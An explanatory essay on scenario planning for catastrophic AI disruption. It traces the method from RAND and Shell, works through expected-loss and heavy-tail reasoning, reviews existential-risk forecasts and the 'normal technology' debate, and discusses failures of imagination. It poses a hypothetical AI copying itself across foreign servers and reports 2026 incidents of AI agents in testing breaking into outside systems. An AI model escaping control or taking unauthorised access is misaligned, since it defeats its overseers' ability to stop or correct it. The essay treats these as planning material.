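# Scenario planning for catastrophic AI disruption

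## What scenario planning is and where it came from

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can predict the future with confidence. Planners describe a few contrasting futures, each in enough detail to reason about, and ask how their present plans would fare in each. The French government, the American military and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, began using the method in the 1950s, and the oil company Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, according to Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*. Planners now also apply it to artificial intelligence, including AI disruptions severe enough to overwhelm a state's normal means of response.

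If an AI system were copying itself onto rented computers abroad, no government could say from experience who would notice, who would be in charge, or what they could lawfully do. Such an event seems less remote after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' systems.

A forecast estimates how likely an event is by a given date. "There is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic AI disruption before 2030" (an invented figure) is a forecast, and anyone can score it in 2030. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the event could happen. For example, a clerk at a hosting company in another country queries some odd payments. The AI's developer needs two days to confirm that the software is its own. By then copies are running in four countries, and one of those governments is not responding. The scenario is not a prediction, but working through it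 may reveal that the emergency plan names no official with authority to ask a foreign company to switch off a customer's machines. The exercise tests that plan, which sets out who does what, with which powers and what money. Strategic foresight is the broader organised work an institution does on possible futures to inform decisions it has to make now.

Pierre Wack, a retired Shell planner, described the company's method in two articles. Forecasts do well when the past is a fair guide, but the first article, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), argued that this also makes them dangerous, because they fail at turning points, when people need them most. Wack reports that in the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts predicted that the American economy would grow by 2.1 per cent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 per cent.

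Experts disagree about the probability of self-copying AI and about the model that should be used to estimate it. For example, they disagree about whether such a system could pay for its own computing and how fast hosting companies would find it. This kind of disagreement is called deep uncertainty. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* describes one response, the Oxford approach, whose practitioners refuse to assign probabilities to scenarios and ask only that they be plausible, challenging and useful. This avoids false precision, but it gives a finance ministry no guide to how much to spend on each scenario.

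### From nuclear war to oil

The term "scenario" in this sense comes from Herman Kahn, who studied nuclear war at RAND in the 1950s. No war had been fought with nuclear weapons on both sides, so Kahn had no record to extrapolate from. Instead, he wrote stories of how events might unfold, told as if by people in the future looking back. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, draws on Wack's papers and British government archives to recount how Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell RAND's methods to corporations, with Shell an early client. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls the method that corporations adopted from thermonuclear defence a "non-calculative technique".

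A French school developed at the same time around Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. The Americans came to attach likelihoods to their futures, while the French came to ask which future ought to happen. According to *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history by two former Shell employees, Shell's planners knew both schools but instead asked whether a future was plausible.

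Shell had reason to look for a new planning method because its computerised system of 1965 looked six years ahead and in effect assumed more of the same, while oil projects tie up money for much longer. So the company assigned a veteran manager, Ted Newland, to think about the year 2000. In 1967 he and Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, took part in a Hudson exercise under Kahn that tested whether growth could go on forever, according to the historian Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021). Wack joined the London planning group in 1971.

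The early work failed, by Wack's own account. The team showed top management four futures: steady growth, a tripling of the oil-exporting governments' tax take, a long slowdown, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Each was internally consistent and together they covered a wide range, but managers did not know how to use them. He thought the set only restated uncertainties everyone already knew about and gave no basis for judging between them.

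The planners then looked at what each player in the oil market wanted. They sorted the exporting countries by the size of their reserves and by how much extra revenue each could usefully spend. Wack reports that no country had both large reserves and a use for much more revenue. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil than it did, but it would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave the oil in the ground. Iran could use the money, but its reserves would soon start to run down, so it would do better to push for higher prices than to pump more. Import demand was rising fast and spare capacity was vanishing. Wack used the term "predetermined elements" for events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to arrive. His example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which makes it possible to predict roughly which day the water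 will reach each town downstream.

In September 1972 the team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, an oil supply disruption arrived in 1975, and the three versions differed in whether markets, governments or nobody dealt with it. In the B family, there was enough oil. The planners barely believed in the B family and included it to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as usual. One B scenario needed three "miracles", the first of which was in exploration. Every oil province had to yield the required reserves at the same time, and Shell's own staff gave each a 30 per cent chance of doing so. With just three provinces and independent chances, the probability is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3 per cent.

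### What Shell did and did not foresee

War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, Arab exporters cut off supplies, and the price of oil rose fourfold. In the popular account, Shell foresaw the crisis. In a book marking forty years of its scenarios, Shell (2013) says its planners had challenged management to imagine an oil crisis, so decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst" when one came.

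Wack's own account is more modest. His team correctly foresaw a jump in prices and much of its cause, which was that exporters would hold back output for their own good reasons, but it got the date wrong. The 1972 scenarios tied the disruption to the scheduled 1975 renegotiation of a price agreement between the companies and the exporters. They included war in the region only as one of the accidents that a market with no spare capacity could not absorb. By 1973 the planners regarded a disruption as certain, but Wack writes that they did not know how soon it would come, how high prices would go or how the players would react.

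Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, gives a price forecast that Wack leaves out. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), he reports that the most extreme scenario in Shell's January 1973 book had crude oil reaching $6.15 a barrel. He says he had privately guessed $10 to $12, which was in line with the actual rise. If his memory is right, Shell's worst case was little more than half the actual price. Jefferson also disputes when "the Rapids", Wack's image of a company hearing white water around the bend, first appeared. Wack presents it as the theme of the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson dates it to October 1974, a year after the embargo. The river diagram that Turnbull prints to illustrate the 1972 presentation also comes from the October 1974 book, which supports Jefferson's account.

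Wack writes that after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He thought the 1973 set did better, but he adds that the events of October convinced any managers who still had doubts, so part of the mental preparation came only with the crisis. The profile *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), which draws on both of his 1985 articles, quotes him as saying that the change of perception a scenario aims at "more often than not" fails to happen. It also gives his two tests of a scenario, which are whether it left out something important and whether it led anyone to act, and the 1972 set does poorly on the second.

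Scenarios did influence how Shell invested some of its money, but the results don't reflect well on the method. Jefferson traces Shell's 1973 purchase of half of a nuclear reactor business to an early scenario in which coal and nuclear power gained on oil. Shell had left the business by 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. BP and other companies were also issuing warnings similar to Shell's. The oil shock is good evidence that careful analysis of other people's interests can reveal a disruption in advance. But nobody knows how Shell would have done without scenarios, so the evidence that they helped the company is weak.

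### Governments take it up

Turnbull describes how the British government heard the warning before most of Shell's managers did. On 5 October 1971 Shell's David Barran and Victor Rothschild, a former Shell research director who now ran the government's internal think-tank, told the prime minister, Edward Heath, to expect a world energy crisis in ten to twenty-five years. The Treasury and the trade department expected oil prices to fall. Rothschild followed up with a written briefing, which Heath shelved for fear of confusing ministers. By May 1973 Rothschild's staff had produced three scenarios of their own, with oil at $3.75, $6 and $9 a barrel, while the trade department still predicted a fall. Shell's head of planning presented the company's remedies to the government that December, when the crisis was already under way, and remembered the head of the civil service sleeping through most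 of the talk.

Britain had a scenario with roughly the right oil price five months ahead, but no settled way of deciding between it and a comfortable departmental forecast. Shell also had its own interests. Turnbull argues that it wanted to head off nationalisation and heavy regulation, and Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* treats the scenarios as tools for persuading governments that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. Ministers therefore had some reason to be wary of Shell's warning, and they would have the same reason to be wary of a scenario written by an AI company today.

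Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s, did the most to spread the method beyond Shell. Later that decade he, Wack and their colleague Napier Collyns set up the Global Business Network, a consultancy that trained leaders of large companies. Schwartz popularised a grid in which planners cross two uncertain factors and describe the four resulting futures. Wilkinson and Kupers say the grid was never central at Shell, although many people take it for the Shell method. Wack had tried much the same approach in France in 1970, crossing gas supply with market regulation, and got only obvious and conflicting advice.

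Public bodies still adopted scenarios widely. Wilkinson and Kupers cite an American government report of the early 2000s that traced 85 per cent of the scenario studies it surveyed to Shell's process. Wack himself worked on scenarios for South Africa after apartheid, according to Saïd Business School's *Pierre Wack Memorial Library*, and the British government has since published a set of scenarios for AI in 2030. Leaders did not always accept the scenarios their planners wrote. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where planners wrote three scenarios that took account of commercial spaceflight. At a retreat in 2006, the centre's leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, rejected them and wrote their own. One of the rejected ideas, that the centre should link NASA with outside partners, later shaped the centre's strategy.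 The study's lead author had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, so this is an insider's interpretation of why the strategy changed.

### What people use scenarios for

The history runs together three uses that need different materials.

Wack's main aim was to widen what people consider. He wanted to change how managers pictured the world, and thought a well-written document that failed to do so was worthless. For the self-copying AI, a minister who thinks of AI policy as product regulation might be shown a case with no product on sale and nobody to fine. A vivid story can show this without much legal or technical detail.

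Testing a policy takes more discipline, because the planners must fix a set of scenarios and run the same policy through each. Shell asked its larger refining and marketing companies to check their strategies against two crisis scenarios and one in which the world muddled through. In 1973 it added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure regret, meaning how much worse off Shell would be for having prepared too early than if it had made the best choice for that future. A government could test a proposed power to shut down data centres in the same way, and would find that it works when the AI's copies are running at home but does little when they are abroad. The exercise can easily become paperwork that doesn't affect decisions. In another study that Chermack and colleagues summarise, Wade and co-authors examined the climate scenarios of 24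 large Australian companies and found that only some could point to a decision that had changed.

In a rehearsal, people do their own jobs under time pressure and with partial information, while someone presents events to them one at a time. RAND's crisis games on AI are rehearsals. A rehearsal can expose problems that reading would not, such as two agencies each waiting for the other to take charge. As far as Wack's first article shows, Shell's "mentally prepared" managers had not done this. He describes presentations, analysis and economic simulations, but no exercise in which managers had to run the company through an embargo.

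### Four kinds of AI catastrophe

Planners who work on AI mostly discuss four kinds of catastrophe. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and nobody can readily stop them. In an AI-assisted biological attack, people use AI to supply the knowledge or skill they lack to make and release a dangerous pathogen. In an AI-enabled cyberattack, AI finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems faster, or in more places at once, than defenders can repair them. Concentration of power means that a small group, inside a company or a government, uses AI to gain power over everyone else that elections, courts and rivals can no longer take away.

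The self-copying system is a case of loss of control, but officials might not know that for some time. In the first hours, a program spreading across foreign servers could look like either an AI that has escaped its developer or a hostile state's weapon, and their legal options depend on which it is.

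## Catastrophic disruption and the weight of unlikely events

The same AI incident can be a nuisance in one country and a disaster in another, depending largely on how well each can respond. A disruption is catastrophic when its harm is so large or so fast that a state's normal means of response fail, and incremental when existing institutions can absorb it by adjusting gradually.

Suppose an AI-enabled cyberattack stops card payments, transfers and cash machines across a country for a week. The money lost may be modest, since people can postpone many purchases. But if shops cannot pay suppliers and hospitals cannot buy fuel, shortages will begin within a few days. A government that had already arranged for shops to give credit and for the central bank to hand out cash would face an expensive week rather than a struggle to feed people. Planning for such an attack can therefore keep it from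 becoming a catastrophe.

Mass unemployment spread over ten years could do far more harm in total, yet it counts as incremental as long as the state and its institutions can cope. Each year brings new figures, a budget and perhaps an election, so governments can change taxes and benefits and correct mistakes. The unemployment would become catastrophic if a state that relies on wage taxes lost revenue faster than it could replace it.

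A slow loss of human influence over institutions is harder to classify. Ministries, courts and companies might hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until the people nominally in charge could no longer take them back. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as an overt AI takeover, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up and erode political and economic structures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor borrow the distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but doubt that accumulating harms would threaten humanity's existence. The outcome is catastrophic by the definition above, because the state has lost its means of response. But there would be no emergency to trigger an emergency plan, so planners would have to decide beforehand which steps are hard to reverse and watch for those. Power could become concentrated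 in the same gradual way.

### Expected loss

The argument for planning around the tail (unlikely events that do very large harm) has four premises: the weight of a risk depends on its size as well as its likelihood, the largest events do much of the total harm, historical records tend to understate those events, and preparation can cost less than the harm it prevents.

A risk's expected loss is its yearly probability multiplied by its cost, which gives the average yearly cost over a very long run. A risk with a 1-in-10 chance each year of costing £1bn has an expected loss of £0.1bn a year, while one with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of costing £500bn has an expected loss of £0.5bn a year. The rarer risk costs five times as much on average, although an official with a forty-year career has only about a 4 per cent chance of seeing it happen. A risk register that excluded everything below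 a set likelihood could omit the costlier risk.

This calculation treats a £500bn loss as 500 separate losses of £1bn, which probably understates the rare risk. A government can borrow £1bn to repair flood damage, but £500bn is about a sixth of Britain's annual output, and an event that large could damage the banks and tax offices needed to fund repairs. However, the result depends on a probability that nobody can check. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to £0.05bn and the common risk becomes the larger one.

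The government should base its spending on how much a plan would reduce the expected loss, not on the expected loss itself. A plan that would cut the £500bn loss by a fifth saves £0.1bn a year on average, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. If no plan would help, the government should spend nothing, however large the loss. It also can't count on AI companies to pay for the preparation. Kolt (2024) argues in a law review article that organisations building AI are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm it causes.

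### Heavy tails

The second premise, that the largest events cause much of the harm, is true of some risks and false of others. Statisticians often use a Pareto law to describe the risks for which it is true. Above some minimum size m, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where the exponent a determines how quickly large losses become rare. Doubling the size of the loss cuts the chance of exceeding it to a quarter when a is 2, but only to a little under half when a is 1.1. With an exponent that low, losses grow almost as fast as their probability falls.

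It follows from the formula that the worst fraction p of events, those larger than m × p^(-1/a), account for p^(1-1/a) of all losses. For the worst 1 per cent of events, this share is about 66 per cent when a is 1.1 and 10 per cent when a is 2. When a is 1.1, a planner who prepared perfectly for the other 99 per cent of events would have dealt with about a third of the harm. When a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite.

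Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined pandemics over the past 2,500 years and found their death tolls extremely heavy-tailed. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts the tail exponent for pandemics clearly below 1. Deaths from car accidents and falls from ladders don't have this heavy tail, because one accident does not cause a thousand more, whereas infections cause more infections. Cirillo and Taleb complain that policymakers often rely on work that treats pandemic risks as thin-tailed, which makes any precaution look like an overreaction.

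The average number of deaths can't actually be infinite, since a pandemic can't kill more people than there are. Analysts can cap the distribution or make its far end fall away faster. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes both remedies and acknowledges that nobody can be sure any real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model. But when the exponent is below 1, the average depends mainly on where the analyst puts the cap, and ordinary events in the record hardly affect it. Taleb advises against basing risk management on the expected average at all. This is a problem for the case for tail planning, which started from an expected average.

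Past losses also mislead because the record may be too short to include a rare event. An event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year has a 95 per cent chance of not happening in any given fifty years. Most fifty-year records would therefore show a cost of zero for a risk that costs an average of £0.5bn a year. Records of war deaths have the same problem. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) estimates a "shadow mean", which allows for wars larger than any in the record. When smaller wars are included, this estimate is almost three times the recorded average.

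There is no record of AI catastrophes, so any exponent for them would be a guess. The analogy with pandemics is useful where harm multiplies. A pathogen made with AI's help would spread as other pathogens do, and software that copies itself spreads much like an infection. The analogy is of little use for a seizure of power.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that not knowing the right model is itself a reason to worry about extreme outcomes. Using climate change as his example, he showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that planners who are unsure of a model's basic parameters should give extreme outcomes more probability than if they knew those parameters, even after learning from the evidence.

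Suppose, as a toy example, that damage follows a bell curve, and planners see a 90 per cent chance that its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1 unit and a 10 per cent chance that it is 3. The probability of damage at least 6 units above average is about one in a billion if the spread is 1, and 2.3 per cent if it is 3. Weighting the two gives about 0.23 per cent, or 1 in 440, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the favoured model is wrong.

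Weitzman's "dismal theorem" adds an assumption about preferences: the less people have left, the more each further loss hurts, without limit. The harm from worse outcomes can then grow faster than their probability falls. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) summarizes the result as showing that, under limited conditions, society has an indefinitely large expected loss from improbable, high-consequence events.

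William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, thought the theorem led to implausible conclusions. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* reports his calculation that, under the theorem, the world would pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of an asteroid strike. At that rate, avoiding a strike that was certain to happen would be worth 10^24 dollars, or roughly ten billion years of the world's present output. Reason puts actual spending on finding and tracking dangerous asteroids at perhaps $4 million a year.

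The low spending doesn't settle the matter, because people may simply neglect rare risks. Nordhaus's objection is stronger when there are several risks. A rule that requires unlimited spending on one tiny probability requires it on all of them, which leaves no way to choose among them. Precautions can also carry a small chance of disaster themselves. The theorem can't be used to set a budget, but the toy example still holds. An official who says that nobody has a good model of AI catastrophe has not shown that the risk is small.

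### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Nordhaus's objection concerns a chance of one in 100 billion. Most people who have tried to estimate the risk from AI put it far higher.

The most careful attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts in the risks concerned, and half were "superforecasters", who had shown they could predict events a year or two ahead. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone and then joined online groups of their own type. The experts and superforecasters also debated each other, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work. Participants could not be rewarded in time for accurate forecasts about 2100, so the institute tested bonuses for people who wrote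 persuasive arguments and also predicted other participants' forecasts well.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, according to the online Longterm Wiki. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians for extinction from any cause of 6 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 and 9 per cent. The gap on AI matters for budgets because, other things being equal, a preparation worth £8m a year on the experts' figure is worth about £1m a year on the superforecasters'.

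Participants still disagreed after four months of argument. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. They think it more likely that people looked for confirmation of what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where a wrong answer would not embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

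Some of the disagreement may come from who took part. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Online commenters on the institute's announcement also pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter noted that when the researchers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. A member of the institute's staff, giving a personal view, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, but it would have to be very much weaker for the difference between 3 and 0.38 per cent to be meaningful.

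By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the example of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

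Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found no link between a person's accuracy and their view of long-run risk, so the results give little reason to think the experts are also right about extinction. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Questions like these partly reward forecasters for assuming that nothing dramatic will occur, so they are a poor test of judgement about catastrophe.

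Surveys of AI researchers produce higher estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey with a mean estimate of 14.4 per cent for extinction within a century. A few very high answers can raise a mean substantially, so this figure should not be compared with the tournament's medians. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, but they were told to assume that AI outperformed people at every task.

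Individual estimates are even looser. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists figures from 10 per cent to 99.9 per cent and warns that many people give no date and mean different things by "doom". It lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists it as about 50 per cent, which suggests that even the compilers are recording different quantities.

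Newer work has done more to explain the disagreement than to reduce it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who encounter them, or worried people may seek them out. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100. That figure covers all causes and doesn't isolate the risk from AI.

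### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They argue that a probability needs either a record of similar past events, such as the car accidents an insurer can count, or a precise model, such as the rules of poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so an estimate is only someone's personal judgement. The wide spread of estimates supports them, as does an older complaint in foreign policy that explicit numbers make subjective judgements look more rigorous than they are. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes this complaint.

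Forecasters can answer that a government can't avoid guessing. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) argues that every policy contains a prediction. A finance ministry that spends nothing on AI emergencies is acting as if they were very unlikely, or as if preparing wouldn't help, and nobody can examine that assumption until someone states it. Tetlock also has evidence that stated probabilities can be accurate. In a tournament for an American intelligence agency, his best forecasters scored 30 per cent better than career CIA analysts who had access to classified information.

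That result covers questions with answers a few months away, and Scoblic and Tetlock admit that forecasts three to five years ahead become increasingly hard to tell from random guesses. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. So some of the leading forecasters concede much of the deep-uncertainty case. The numbers are probably good enough to show that informed people do not regard AI catastrophe as a one-in-a-billion event, but not to rank it against floods or set a budget. Planners who accept this can use decision rules that need no probabilities.

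Scoblic and Tetlock propose using scenarios and forecasts together because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. A set of scenarios can cover such a wide range of futures that it doesn't help people decide what to do. Vivid scenarios can also mislead people, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Forecasts are precise, but each covers only a small piece of the future.

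Their method starts with a few contrasting scenarios. For each one, planners write a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would show whether events were heading that way. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. For a scenario in which China comes to dominate, they suggest asking whether its economy will grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and whether it will control a particular island in the South China Sea by a given date. Forecasters then assign probabilities to the questions and keep them up to date. If the probabilities in a whole cluster move the same way, the government has a warning before any of the events has happened.

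A cluster of questions about the self-copying AI might include "Before 31 December 2027, will any AI developer confirm that one of its models ran for more than 24 hours on computers that neither the developer nor a customer had rented for it?" Other questions could cover how long hosting companies take to remove such software, or whether a model has earned enough to pay for its own computing. RAND staff and a Metaculus colleague have since turned the idea into a five-step procedure in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. They break scenarios into drivers and observable signals, turn the signals into forecasting questions, and feed the answers back into the scenarios. They choose the questions by how much an answer would help with a decision.

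The proposal drew six commentaries in a forecasting journal. In their reply, *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) acknowledge that several commentators doubted it could work under deep uncertainty. The tournament on existential risk gives this doubt some support, because its most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators while disagreeing about extinction. If both groups expect the same events over the next few years, those events will not show which group is right. Question clusters would work better for a danger that builds through visible stages, such as cyberattacks of growing scale, than for one that gives little warning.

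### AI as normal technology

Another objection to planning around unlikely catastrophes is that it rests on a mistaken view of how technology changes the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, makes this argument most fully. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but did so over decades and left people in control.

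They distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them and from adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a method suddenly, but companies then have to build something with it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factories took nearly forty years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

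Their case against catastrophe relies heavily on this slowness. They argue that a company would not give an AI system control over anything important until the system had done well in less important jobs. A system that took instructions dangerously literally, for example by stealing paperclips when asked to fetch some quickly, would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They recognise that a system might hide its aims, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. Astronomers gave it a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth because their measurements were uncertain, and further observation settled the matter, whereas more observation would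 do far less to settle the chance of nuclear war.

The policy argument is stronger because it does not depend on being right about any of this. Licences, bans on freely downloadable models and other measures against an uncontrollable superintelligence tend to concentrate AI in a few hands. If AI turns out to be normal, those measures would worsen the risks of concentrated power, and a single theft or leak could defeat the measures themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to take a shock and keep working. They would fund early warning systems, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and build technical expertise in government. They would also help hospitals and power companies find weaknesses in their own systems, and have companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences. Most of these measures help whether or not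 an attacker uses AI, and whether or not AI ever becomes superintelligent, so they should also appeal to a planner who can't assign probabilities.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay in reply, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly, but thinks it could become dangerous quickly, because new capabilities emerge that even the developers did not expect. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede in reply that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the transition.

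Loss of control raises a similar difficulty, which they deal with less fully. Their 2025 essay locates AI's risks mainly in deployment, after a product leaves the laboratory. But the AI agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026 were still being tested. No customer had adopted them, and nobody had given them access to the systems they entered. The harm was far from catastrophic, so the incidents don't refute the view that catastrophe is unlikely, but they do show that slow adoption doesn't protect against a system that gains access without permission.

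Kapoor and Narayanan also explain why governments have done so little about resilience even where both camps support it. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they think the American federal government is bad at all of these. An order against a few AI companies is much easier to issue. They warn that governments that neglect resilience will eventually be forced to take more drastic and less effective measures.

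Their own tests for an "extraordinary" measure allow some preparation for unlikely catastrophes. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on harm that has not yet appeared, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A power to shut down a data centre would score low on the first and third tests if a legislature debated it beforehand and it could be used only once an AI system there was out of control. Without such a law, ministers might well attempt the same shutdown by emergency decree, which would bypass normal lawmaking entirely.

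## Failure of imagination

When a disaster catches a government without a plan, people often blame a failure of imagination. They mean that an institution did not prepare for an event because it never seriously considered it. An institution has seriously considered an event only if someone whose job covers it has worked out how it could happen and what the institution would do, and the result has reached people who can act on it. An institution can therefore fail in this way even if one of its employees thought of the event.

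A government can be just as unprepared for an event that somebody did imagine. Its officials may have judged the event too unlikely to plan for, or ignored a warning about it. Or they may have accepted the danger, but nobody provided the money, staff or legal powers to prepare for it.

Suppose a country cannot stop an AI that is copying itself across rented computers. If no official ever worked through such a case, the failure was one of imagination. If a ministry worked through it and put the chance at one in a million, any failure was one of judgement. If the security service sent a warning that no minister read, the government ignored it. If the cabinet approved an emergency team but never hired anyone, it failed to fund a preparation it had accepted. Scenarios could help in the first case, but would do little for a cabinet that already believes the danger is real and won't spend money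 on it.

Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer (2020), in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, grade surprise in a similar way, from a threat officials had not considered to one they thought possible but unlikely. They keep surprise separate from preparedness, because a government that never saw an event coming may still cope if its soldiers and emergency workers can handle many kinds of crisis. They also warn that decision-makers may unconsciously exaggerate how surprised they were, to justify having done nothing. An inquiry therefore needs records from before the event to test any claim that nobody could have imagined it.

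### Pearl Harbor

The classic case is Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, in December 1941. *Pearl Harbor*, by the RAND historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962), describes a government that could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predict Japan's diplomatic and military moves. But the clues to this attack were scattered among several agencies, and many other signals pointed to an advance southward or into Siberia. Ten days before the attack, the Navy Department sent a "war warning" that named the Philippines, the Thai or Kra peninsula and possibly Borneo as the expected targets (reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, OLLI at George Mason University).

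SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints much of the economist's foreword to Wohlstetter's book. "Rarely has a government been more expectant," Schelling wrote. "We just expected wrong." He thought planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. An event they have not examined looks strange, so they think it improbable and see no reason to examine it. He called the result a "poverty of expectations", in which officials worry constantly about a few dangers that are familiar rather than likely.

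This makes imagination harder to distinguish from judgement. An official who calls an event very unlikely may have studied how it could happen, or may only mean that it sounds odd. Schelling argued that Pearl Harbor was a long shot for Japan, but so was war with the United States, and once Japan had decided on war the attack was hardly reckless. American planners had also forgotten that a fleet stationed to deter an enemy makes an excellent target. An analyst who had started from Japan's side, as Shell's planners later did with the oil exporters, might well have given the attack a higher probability. So a low estimate should count as a judgement, rather than a failure of imagination, only if someone first worked out how the event could happen.

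Schelling attributed government surprise to other failures besides a lack of imagination. Responsibility may be assigned so vaguely that nobody acts, intelligence may be too secret to give to the people who need it, or an alarm may have gone off so often that someone has disconnected it. In those cases somebody did foresee the danger, or at least had the means to detect it.

### The attacks of September 2001

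The 9/11 Commission made the phrase "failure of imagination" famous. *Foresight—and Hindsight*, a chapter of its final report, lists failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. But the Commission also acknowledged there that a suicide hijacking was "imaginable, and imagined". The chapter's evidence is easier to interpret when sorted by why each agency did not prepare.

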